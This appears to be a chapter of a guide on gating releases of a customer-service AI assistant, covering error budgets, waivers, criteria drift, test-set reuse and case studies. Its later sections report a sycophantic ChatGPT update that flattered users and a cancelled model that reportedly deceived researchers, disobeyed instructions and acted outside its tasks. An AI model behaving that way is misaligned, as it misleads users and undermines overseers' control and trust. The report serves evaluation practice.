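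The median run took about seven minutes and the longest about 13. The questions ran one at a time, so each extra question added roughly six seconds. At that speed, R3's 1,200 attempts would take two hours, which is fine overnight but too slow to run after every edit.

### Did people agree with the gate?

The study also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual responses with those of two people and an LLM judge, none of whom saw what the gate had decided. The judge's agreement with the gate was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.13. The published agreement figures are enough to work out how many responses each person rejected:

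| | Rejected, out of 20 that the gate failed | Rejected, out of 40 that the gate passed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 7 | 9 |
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 |

The second person rejected 10% of both groups, so the gate's verdict told you nothing about what that person would think.

Maiorano argues that the gate and the judge detect different problems. Of the 20 failures, 16 were replies that took too long and four involved problems such as sending a question to the wrong agent. A reader can't see either in the text. This reasonably explains why the gate failed some good replies, but it doesn't justify passing bad ones. The judge rejected nine of the 40 replies that passed the gate, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off early. If the judge was right, the gate missed content problems in more than a fifth of those replies, while average task success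 was 98%. However, the judge isn't a reliable standard, as its kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with the other.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) extends the record to 83 runs by May. The gate had held 29 of them and rejected none, although the period appears to include the two runs rejected earlier. This may be because the rule changed. The later version rejects a run only if its overall pass rate is below 60%, and both of the runs rejected earlier had 100% task success.

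The later study also used simulated customers who pursued a goal over several messages. Of 21 such runs, one met the standard for promotion, 13 were holds and seven were rejections. The average pass rate on the question bank was 97%, but doing well on it didn't predict success with the simulated customers. Only the question bank controlled the automated gate, so a company could pass nearly every release while customers often failed to get what they wanted.

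Even the one promotion is uncertain. It came on the last of nine runs in one day, with a pass rate of 70%, the minimum required. The nine rates averaged 63% and varied about as much as chance could produce.

### Error budgets

A gate checks one version at a time. Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services, also sets an error budget, which limits the total number of failures over a period.

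*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. Once it exceeds that budget, the team stops all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires an investigation and at least one top-priority repair. The policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so stopping changes is a sensible way to prevent more outages.

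With an error budget, developers and operations staff agree in advance on when to put reliability ahead of new features, so they don't have to argue about it at every release. Developers can release new features until the budget is used up, after which reliability takes priority. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires all stakeholders to approve the reliability target, those responsible for meeting it to agree that they can, and the organisation to commit to using the budget in its decisions.

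Wrong answers are much harder to count than failed requests. A server automatically logs a failed request as a failure, but it logs a confident false reply about a guarantee as a success. Customers who believe the reply have no reason to complain. During early development, DoorDash received about one report a day from employees using its assistant. The company now grades 2,000 sessions a day automatically.

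Suppose the shop receives 20,000 warranty questions every four weeks and allows unacceptable replies to 5% of them, a budget of 1,000. Specialists grade a random sample of 500 replies and find 25 unacceptable. The best estimate for the total is therefore 1,000, exactly the budget, but the confidence interval runs from about 680 to 1,460. The shop has to decide beforehand whether to stop releases when the estimate passes 1,000 or only when the whole interval does. The first rule is safer for customers. If an LLM judge does the grading, the shop also has to correct for the judge's errors.

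Stopping all releases can also be the wrong response. An outage usually ends, and its errors drop out of the four-week total, but an assistant that gives bad replies 6% of the time will keep doing so until somebody changes it. A complete freeze would prevent that change. The shop should stop new features but allow changes meant to reduce the errors, as long as those changes pass the gate.

Severe errors need separate treatment because a random sample can easily miss them. If the shop's limit is 0.1%, it allows 20 severe errors in four weeks. At that rate, a random sample of 500 replies would contain at least one about 40% of the time. The shop would learn more by searching for severe errors directly, for example by checking every refund against the customer's identity and reading every conversation about an electrical fault.

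Thurgood's policy also covers miscounted errors. A team may continue with new features if the errors that used up its budget didn't affect any users. But if it finds real errors that it failed to count and that would have exceeded the budget, it must work on reliability. The second rule would help the shop, because a new judge may reveal months of failures that the old one missed.

### Granting a waiver

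Sometimes releasing a failed version is the best choice. Suppose the current assistant occasionally skips the identity check before paying a refund. A new version fixes this but gets only 87% of warranty questions right, below the 90% threshold. Holding back the new version would leave the more dangerous fault in place.

The shop can handle such cases with a waiver, a recorded decision to release despite a failed threshold. Thurgood's policy is a useful model for waivers because it lists exceptions in advance, names an approver, sends disputes to the chief technology officer and sets a review date.

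The owner of the failed limit should decide whether to waive it. For warranty replies, that is the head of customer service. The engineer who built the version and the product manager can argue for a waiver but can't approve one. Some limits, such as those on paying the wrong person or revealing another customer's data, should never be waived.

The shop should write down the acceptable grounds for a waiver beforehand. These include a more harmful fault in the current version, or a supplier's withdrawal of the current model when no replacement has passed. A launch date isn't a good reason. Neither is a near miss, because if 89% is close enough to 90% this month, somebody will argue next month that 88% is close enough to 89%. If the test itself is faulty, the shop should repair it and run it again instead of granting a waiver.

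A waiver should cover one version for only as long as the repair needs. For example:

"Version 48 may run from 3 to 17 March. It scored 87% on warranty questions, below the 90% threshold. We are releasing it because version 47 skips some identity checks. Staff will approve every warranty reply before the customer sees it. On 17 March, warranty questions go to staff unless a new version has passed. The head of customer service approved this release."

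Estimating the number of extra bad replies makes it harder to understate the harm a waiver could do. The shop expects 10,000 warranty questions in those two weeks, so without the staff checks, a shortfall of three percentage points would mean about 300 more bad replies than the threshold allows. Any bad replies that reach customers should count against the error budget, leaving less room for risky releases later. Extending the waiver should require new evidence and approval from someone more senior.

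### When the supplier changes the model

The shop can usually choose when to change its prompt, but its supplier decides how long a model stays available. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

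Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models, lets customers on its standard service choose whether to upgrade automatically when a new default version appears or only when the old one retires. They can also refuse automatic upgrades, but their application then stops working on the retirement date. Customers get at least two weeks' notice of a new default and can switch back until the old version retires.

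On 31 March 2026, Microsoft replaced two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 for customers on its regional standard service, where GPT-5.1 hadn't been available before. Customers can usually try a replacement on Microsoft's global service about 90 days before a model is retired. Microsoft doesn't grant extensions, and it can shorten the notice if a model has a security or compliance problem.

The shop should treat a supplier's new model as a new version of its own system and put it through the whole gate. In May 2026, DoorDash tried replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash to make its assistant faster, and the assistant's test scores fell sharply. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the system around the model. Gemini sometimes sent a search to a tool in the wrong format, and the prompt left out instructions that Claude had inferred, such as using a store's exact name. After engineers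 fixed these problems, the scores matched the old ones to within the test's normal variation. DoorDash then switched models and monitored live use. Replies came 35% faster, with no loss on its quality measures.

Xu and colleagues don't say how large that normal variation is. If the test can't distinguish scores less than four points apart, a score described as "matched" could be three points lower. The shop would need to set a non-inferiority margin first.

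DoorDash could have kept Claude if the new model had failed. A shop whose supplier is about to retire its current model can't delay the new version indefinitely, and it can't roll back after the retirement date. It needs another option, such as a second supplier's model that has already passed, or enough staff to take over the questions. With 60 days' notice, it should run the first test within days, because the engineers may need several rounds of repairs.

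The shop should also run the old model on a fresh set of requests and save the results before the model becomes unavailable. Otherwise, it will have no baseline for comparing later versions on those requests. The test plan may need changes too. Anthropic's October 2026 interface no longer accepts a temperature setting, which controls how much a model's replies vary, so a plan that sets the temperature to zero won't run on it.

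Suppliers may also change something without the shop noticing. Maiorano acknowledges having no control over updates to the judge model during the study, and recommends repeatedly testing it on a fixed set of labelled cases. The shop could do the same for the assistant by running the same 100 requests every morning. If the assistant normally gets about 95 right but one day gets 80, and nobody on the team has changed anything, the supplier may have changed the model, or someone outside the team may have edited a document or tool.

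## When may the criteria, the test set or the threshold change?

Fixing the criteria before a test assumes that people already know what a good reply looks like, but they often find out only by reading replies. The shop's warranty specialists may not think about whether the assistant should mention the manufacturer's guarantee until they see a reply that leaves it out. Replies with that omission will keep passing if the shop never allows a change, but allowing any change at any time would let the team fit the rules to the results.

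### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift". They had built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine people who built products on language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes. The standard task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets.

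Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke the rule, they decided it was enough if most of the names were. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

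Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would help. The study supports the first claim better than the second. The sessions were short, and most participants were judging a task somebody else had chosen, so they had little reason to arrive with firm views. Nobody followed them long enough to see whether their criteria settled.

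Later studies found the same pattern. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who used language model graders at work scored things like essays and job applications. They discovered their criteria gradually, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), domain experts started with draft criteria and made them more descriptive, then found further disagreements when they compared a chatbot's replies with an LLM judge's scores.

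If a reply reveals an unexpected harm, adding a criterion for it makes the test more complete. But relaxing a criterion because the model keeps violating it makes the test easier to pass, which the advance commitment was meant to prevent.

Some thresholds also have to be set later. The *AI Evaluation Guidelines* from GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers, give example thresholds, such as at least 85% of explanations being technically correct, but say that for some new metrics a team won't know what number to set until users have given feedback. Waiting is reasonable for the length of a reply, but not for payments to the wrong person. A metric can't block a release until it has a threshold, so the shop should decide in advance when it will choose the number (after 500 customer ratings, say) and keep the release small until then.

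### Explore on one set, decide on another

The shop can let its specialists change their minds without giving up the commitment. Suppose it has 600 recent warranty questions and randomly puts 200 in an exploration set, keeping the other 400 for the gate. The specialists read replies to the exploration questions in batches of 50 and change the criteria as often as they like. When a batch leads to no changes, they freeze the criteria, and the assistant answers the 400 gate questions.

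A batch that reveals no new problems doesn't prove that the list is complete, because a problem that affects 3% of replies has a 22% chance of not appearing in a batch of 50. If the specialists notice a new problem while grading the 400, they should still report the score under the frozen criteria and add the new criterion for the next version. But if a reply could cause severe harm, such as by telling a customer to open up a microwave and change the fuse, the shop should hold back the version even if no criterion forbids it.

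Each criterion needs a version number, a date, a reason for every change, and a note of which results the team had seen when it made the change. For an experiment on grading instructions in *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) kept their plan under version control and listed every change with the state of the experiment at the time. Each judge model first had to pass a check by scoring obviously good items above obviously bad ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it gave one pair the same score, so they changed the rule to allow one tie. They labelled this a post hoc relaxation and confirmed that no other past failure would have passed under the new rule. Because they disclosed the change, readers can still object that they rewrote the rule to suit one judge.

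Rewriting criteria to make them clearer may not bring LLM judges closer to human experts. The study's main finding was that after a language model reworded the clauses that five LLM judges disagreed about most, the judges agreed with each other more about news summaries, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

### Changes after the test has begun

Medical researchers also change their plans partway through. CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist, asks them to report any changes to a trial's outcomes after it began, "with reasons" (*Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal*), but they don't always comply. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals that endorse the checklist. They found 354 planned outcomes that the published articles didn't report and 357 new ones that researchers had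 added without saying so (*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*). Psychologists do little better. *Best Laid Plans* finds that most of their departures from registered plans go unreported or are reported unsystematically. The shop should have somebody outside the team compare the plan with the results.

Not every change is suspicious. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* points out that a deviation can make a test more or less demanding, and can make its conclusions more valid. Much depends on what people know when they make the change. In a blind review, trial statisticians look for problems in the data and finalise the analysis without knowing which treatment each patient received. Similarly, if the specialists disagree about a criterion halfway through grading, the shop could have them settle it while replies from the old and new versions are still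 mixed together without labels.

If a rule changes after people know the scores, the shop should report results under both the original and the changed rule, and base its decision on the original. Suppose a version needs 372 correct replies out of 400 and gets 366. The product manager argues that a reply shouldn't fail for leaving out the repair centre's opening hours, because the website shows them next to the chat.

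| | Original rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 370 | 381 |
| New version | 366 | 375 |

The new version scores below the current one under both the existing rule and the proposed one, which nobody would have noticed if the team had regraded only the new version. The new version fails, even though it would pass under the proposed rule and the argument for that rule may be good. The proposed rule can apply to the next version. If the shop can't wait, it should use a waiver and leave the existing rule unchanged.

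### How a test set wears out

Even if nobody edits a test set, it becomes less informative each time engineers use its results to build the next version.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reusing a test set in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the researchers tested every change on the same 2,000 cases. In one setup, they kept the best-scoring change from each round if it seemed to help. Over 30 runs, 75 of the roughly 390 changes they kept (19%) gave no improvement on 50,000 separate cases. But the reused cases overstated the total gain by only 0.43 percentage points, when the real gain was about seven. Reusing the cases therefore distorted the final score only slightly, but it was a poor way to tell whether any one change had helped.

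*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) is more reassuring. It notes that heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed informative, and in its experiments AI research agents found models that also did well on fresh data. But when the agents had access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Ordinary development may therefore do limited damage to a test set's reliability, while pressure to pass may do much more. The smallest validation sets in the paper had 5,000 cases, however, and chance affects results more in a set of 400.

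Reusing a test set makes it unreliable sooner when the feedback is detailed. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four public benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and learning from the published results. When they could see scores on separate tasks, their final entry came first on the reused cases but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When they saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49%. No engineer at the shop will submit thousands of versions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their finding is still a reason not to send engineers ten separate scores from the gate after every attempt.

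Test cases can also leak into the system. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, partly because models had been learning from its published problems and solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so faulty tests could explain most of the 19% of tasks the best model still failed. A new test set needs checking as carefully as the one it replaces. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement and later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

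The shop's questions are private, but an engineer could easily paste a failed question and its right answer into the system prompt as an example. The assistant would then get that question right without getting better at others like it.

Finally, customers' requests and the shop's policies change. R3 comes from July to September, so it contains few returns of Christmas presents. When the shop extends its return window from 28 days to 30, some of the recorded answers become wrong.

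The shop can detect all of this by testing the same version on a fresh random sample. If it gets 384 out of 400 on R3 but 360 out of 400 on the new requests, the gap is six percentage points, with an interval of about 2.5 to 9.5, so R3 no longer represents what customers ask. The shop should replace R3 and give the old cases to the engineers, who can study every failure in them. A team with only one pool of cases can follow *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) and split the pool repeatedly, choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other.

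### How many labels does a reusable gate need?

Fresh cases are expensive, so it helps to know how long a test set can last. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that calculates this for teams that test each new version of a machine learning model. A team enters the condition a new version must meet, the margin of error, the reliability it wants and the number of versions it expects to test. The system then calculates how many labelled cases the team needs and raises an alarm when the set is used up.

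In the basic method, the number of labels is:

ln(*h*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the margin of error, *δ* is the acceptable chance of a wrong result, and *h* is the number of situations the guarantee has to cover. If developers learn nothing from 32 tests, *h* is 32. If they hear "pass" or "fail" after each test, they can use all the results to date to design the next version. The guarantee then has to cover every possible sequence of 32 results, so *h* is 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

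Renggli and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the team tells developers when a version fails, but replaces the test set as soon as one passes. While a set is in use, the only result developers have heard from it is "fail", so only one sequence of results is possible at each step and *h* goes back to 32.

These are the labels needed to check accuracy in 32 tests with 99.99% reliability:

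| What developers learn | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Failures only, with a new set after each pass | 2,536 per set | 63,381 per set |
| Pass or fail every time | 6,279 | 156,956 |
| Pass or fail, with a new set for every test | 81,152 | about 2 million |

Reusing a test set saves many labels even with full pass-or-fail feedback, because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible feedback sequences. Telling developers each score to the nearest percentage point reveals more and, by the same formula, would require about 31,000 labels for a five-point margin. The compromise needs few labels only if versions rarely pass. If every second version passes, the team will use 16 test sets in 32 tests.

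Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since a few engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. The shop's specialists need two minutes per reply, so 6,279 labels would take them 209 hours. With 400 cases and 95% reliability over 32 tests, the formula guarantees accuracy only to within about 9 points if developers hear only about failures, and about 18 points if they hear every result. These are worst-case figures, and experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest the real error would usually be much smaller.

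The method needs fewer labels if the new model's answers differ from the old one's in at most 10% of cases, because people then need to label only the cases that differ. For a one-point margin, that is about 2,200 labels per version. The shop could use this shortcut for refund decisions, which are either the same or different, but not for warranty replies, because their wording differs nearly every time.

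REUSE, a newer method from Sun and colleagues, also returns only the decision. It relies on most attempts failing. If a team has tested 31 versions one at a time and accepted two, only 465 sequences of results are possible, compared with about two billion if any number could have been accepted. In their experiment, REUSE accepted no false improvements and ended with about the same real gain as the best alternative. A simpler method that divided the allowed error equally among the tests also accepted no false improvements, but with 2,000 cases it gained only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. REUSE probably did better because it allows more error in early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

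Hiding scores may not seriously handicap engineers. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that were told only whether a model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw every score. Engineers working on a chatbot still need to read bad replies, but they can find them in the exploration set and in retired test sets.

### Comparing scores over time

Teams add cases when they discover new problems, but the new average can't then be compared with earlier ones. Suppose version 5 gets 380 of R3's 400 requests right, or 95%. The shop then adds 100 difficult requests involving gift cards and split payments. Version 6 gets 384 of the original requests and 70 of the new ones right, or 454 out of 500 (91%). The score drops by four points even though the assistant does slightly better on the original requests.

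The shop can avoid this confusion by keeping the original 400 cases as a fixed core and reporting the added cases separately. It should run version 5 on the added cases too, since only that comparison shows whether version 6 handles them better. When the core becomes outdated, the shop should run one version on both the old and new cores before retiring the old core. If that version scores 95% on the old core and 91% on the new one, the new core is about four points harder, subject to the uncertainty in both scores.

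A fixed core still won't help if the graders change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had stayed the same. Voters can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers started with higher standards than earlier ones had. Voters' preferences between the two models showed no trend in 2024.

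The votes don't include the text of the questions, so people may have asked harder ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the rise remained when they compared only easy English questions, and it was similar for strong and weak models. They also used other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) made a similar correction by having people rate some of the same research ideas in two rounds.

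The shop could mix the same 100 saved replies into each batch that its specialists grade. If they accepted 92 of these in March but only 86 in September, their standard has probably become stricter, and a version that scores 88% in September might have scored about 94% in March. An LLM judge's standard can shift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated this by adding an instruction to choose the lower score whenever two seemed plausible.

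### Raising a threshold

If every version passes, the threshold may be too low. But the shop should keep the check that blocks refunds above £100 even if no version ever fails it.

The case for raising a threshold is stronger when recent versions have all scored well above it, for example if the threshold is 92% and the last five versions scored between 97% and 98%. The shop shouldn't set the new threshold at the best of those scores, because that score probably includes some luck. Before raising the threshold, it should also read the remaining failures. If most of them come from wrong answer keys, as many did in SWE-bench Verified, a higher threshold would favor versions that reproduce the mistakes in the keys.

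Rising customer expectations are another reason for a change. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). If a shop keeps its threshold fixed for years, its customers may become less satisfied while the score stays the same. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and a current one. The fixed standard shows whether the assistant has changed, and the current one helps the shop decide whether the assistant is still good enough.

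If the shop raises the threshold, it should announce the change before it tests the next version. It also has to decide what to do with the version already in use, which may not meet the new threshold. Leaving that version in place while the engineers improve it is usually sensible, unless the shop raised the threshold because it discovered a serious harm.

### Lowering a threshold

A lower threshold can be justified when the shop learns something about the cost of errors or the quality of the test. Staff may now check every warranty reply, so fewer mistakes reach customers. The shop may find that somebody calculated the original threshold using £200 as the cost of an error instead of £20. Or it may measure staff accuracy for the first time and find that a threshold meant to match staff was well above their actual accuracy.

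Each of these would have been a good reason before anyone saw the new version's score. A score of 89% and a launch on Monday do not justify a change, and neither does the fact that no version has ever passed. The remaining errors are just as harmful when the threshold is hard to reach, so the shop may have to keep giving those questions to staff.

Real cases are harder to judge because people often find a good reason for a change just when they need one. The EvalGen participants who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have realised that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The shop can ask the owner of the limit to judge the argument for a lower threshold without seeing the latest score. It can also apply the lower threshold to versions it previously rejected, much as Han and Kim checked their relaxed rule against earlier failures.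 If a version that everyone still agrees was bad would now pass, the new threshold is too low. The lower threshold should apply only from the next version, so that nobody can use it to pass one that has already failed.

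## Why do bad releases pass, and why are gates overridden?

Suppose a new version of the shop's assistant passes every test and then starts talking customers out of refunds they are owed. Perhaps nobody tested for this behaviour, or the test couldn't detect it. Or a member of staff may have noticed the problem before the release and a manager went ahead anyway. The shop needs to find out which happened, because the fix could be a new test, a better version of an old one, or more authority for the person who raised the warning. A single release can go wrong in more than one of these ways, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

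### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran by default on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI updated every few months. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI picked a handful of candidates with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out.

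HH was also sycophantic, which means that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's checks gave mixed results:

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
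| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| User trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | What the model is like to talk to | Slightly "off" |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the problem was well known. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

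The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it judged HH by the same kind of feedback that engineers had used in training. They had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a trial too, even if it does so by flattery. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy flattery during a trial and only later regret having believed it.

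*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and judges the reply. The shop can avoid this by having its specialists grade replies to other people's questions.

The two accounts differ on what the expert testers said. OpenAI says some of them felt the behaviour was slightly off, but were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up an internal messaging channel to discuss its sycophancy. If their report is right, the warning was specific enough to test. OpenAI launched HH anyway because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

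The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users began complaining immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital, and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably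 accounts for few of these cases. A rollback only makes users as safe as they were with the restored version, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run on GG either.

### Should a tester's impression block a release?

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, consider letting volunteers try some versions early, and publish the known limitations of each update. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches, so a model that made up more facts than the previous one could still have passed.

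Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials outweigh the expert testers' judgement. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to look at, most of them favourable. He writes that odd behaviour is common in new models and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad.

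The episode shows that the testers were right once, but not how often they doubted versions that turned out to be fine. Suppose one version in 20 is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad versions and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 versions, they would object to four of the five bad ones and 19 of the 95 good ones. If every objection blocked a release, the company would reject nearly five good versions for each bad one it stopped.

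A better rule is to hold the release after an objection while the testers look for evidence. They might have two days to name the behaviour and collect examples. Other graders then compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. For HH, they could have asked whether each reply praised an idea that deserved criticism. The check would delay the 19 good versions by a few days, but it would give the company a measurement to compare with the user trial. It would probably have caught HH, since ordinary users noticed the flattery almost at once.

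### Building the missing test

OpenAI built a sycophancy test and reported the first results for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5 and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

The live results are the stronger evidence, even though OpenAI calls them preliminary. Engineers had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good result on a similar test is less surprising. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, adds that training against one visible kind of bad behaviour may only make that behaviour harder to notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now. But a grader that misses subtle flattery would give the same good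 score whether the flattery had disappeared or become less obvious.

Some outside evidence suggests the improvement was real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A test that scores single replies could easily miss that weakness.

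In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for replies to people who may be experiencing psychosis or mania. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. Such tests can show whether a new version has improved, but their error rates don't show how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

A test built after one failure may also do nothing to prevent a different one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No drop in test scores revealed the habit, which grew over several releases. It was mostly harmless, but a harmful habit could have spread the same way.

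Testing on real conversations is a broader approach. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. An automatic system then labelled the new replies for safety problems. This tests the model on questions people really ask, but the labels cover only the problems that somebody has thought to define. Rewriting only the last reply also can't show how a whole conversation with the new model would have gone.

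### Did OpenAI become more willing to hold a release?

GPT-5's launch gives little evidence of a stricter gate. Its main version did significantly worse than GPT-4o in tests on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI noted that another of its models had done about as badly on hate speech, and judged the bad replies on sexual exploitation to be of low severity. The main version was also worse at following a developer's instructions when users tried to get around them. OpenAI released it and promised improvements. The system card compares these results with GPT-4o's rather than with a required score, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI waived a failed threshold or never had one.

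A low score can come from a flaw in the test rather than the model. OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on hate speech and found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It published the original score with a note so readers could judge the explanation. A team that investigates only low scores will miss the test flaws that make a version look better than it is.

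Quality problems also continued into early 2026, when Altman conceded that a newer version of ChatGPT was worse than the one before, saying "I think we just screwed that up" (Wilkins, *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*).

The clearest sign of change came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had decided for safety reasons not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites similar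 reporting from The New York Times.

OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and here it gave up a model that it expected to be much better at working without human help. The decision may have been easier because the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI already had a new model to sell. The case also doesn't show that the company would hold back a model for getting more facts wrong.

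### When the tests run but miss the fault

Anthropic's best-documented failures involved tests that looked at quality but weren't good enough to catch the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse replies in August and early September 2025. All of them were in the systems that run the models:

- The first sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers then raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
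- The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.
- The third appeared after engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made a model overlook the most likely next word.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, asked engineers to try the models, and released changes to small groups first. It says the tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

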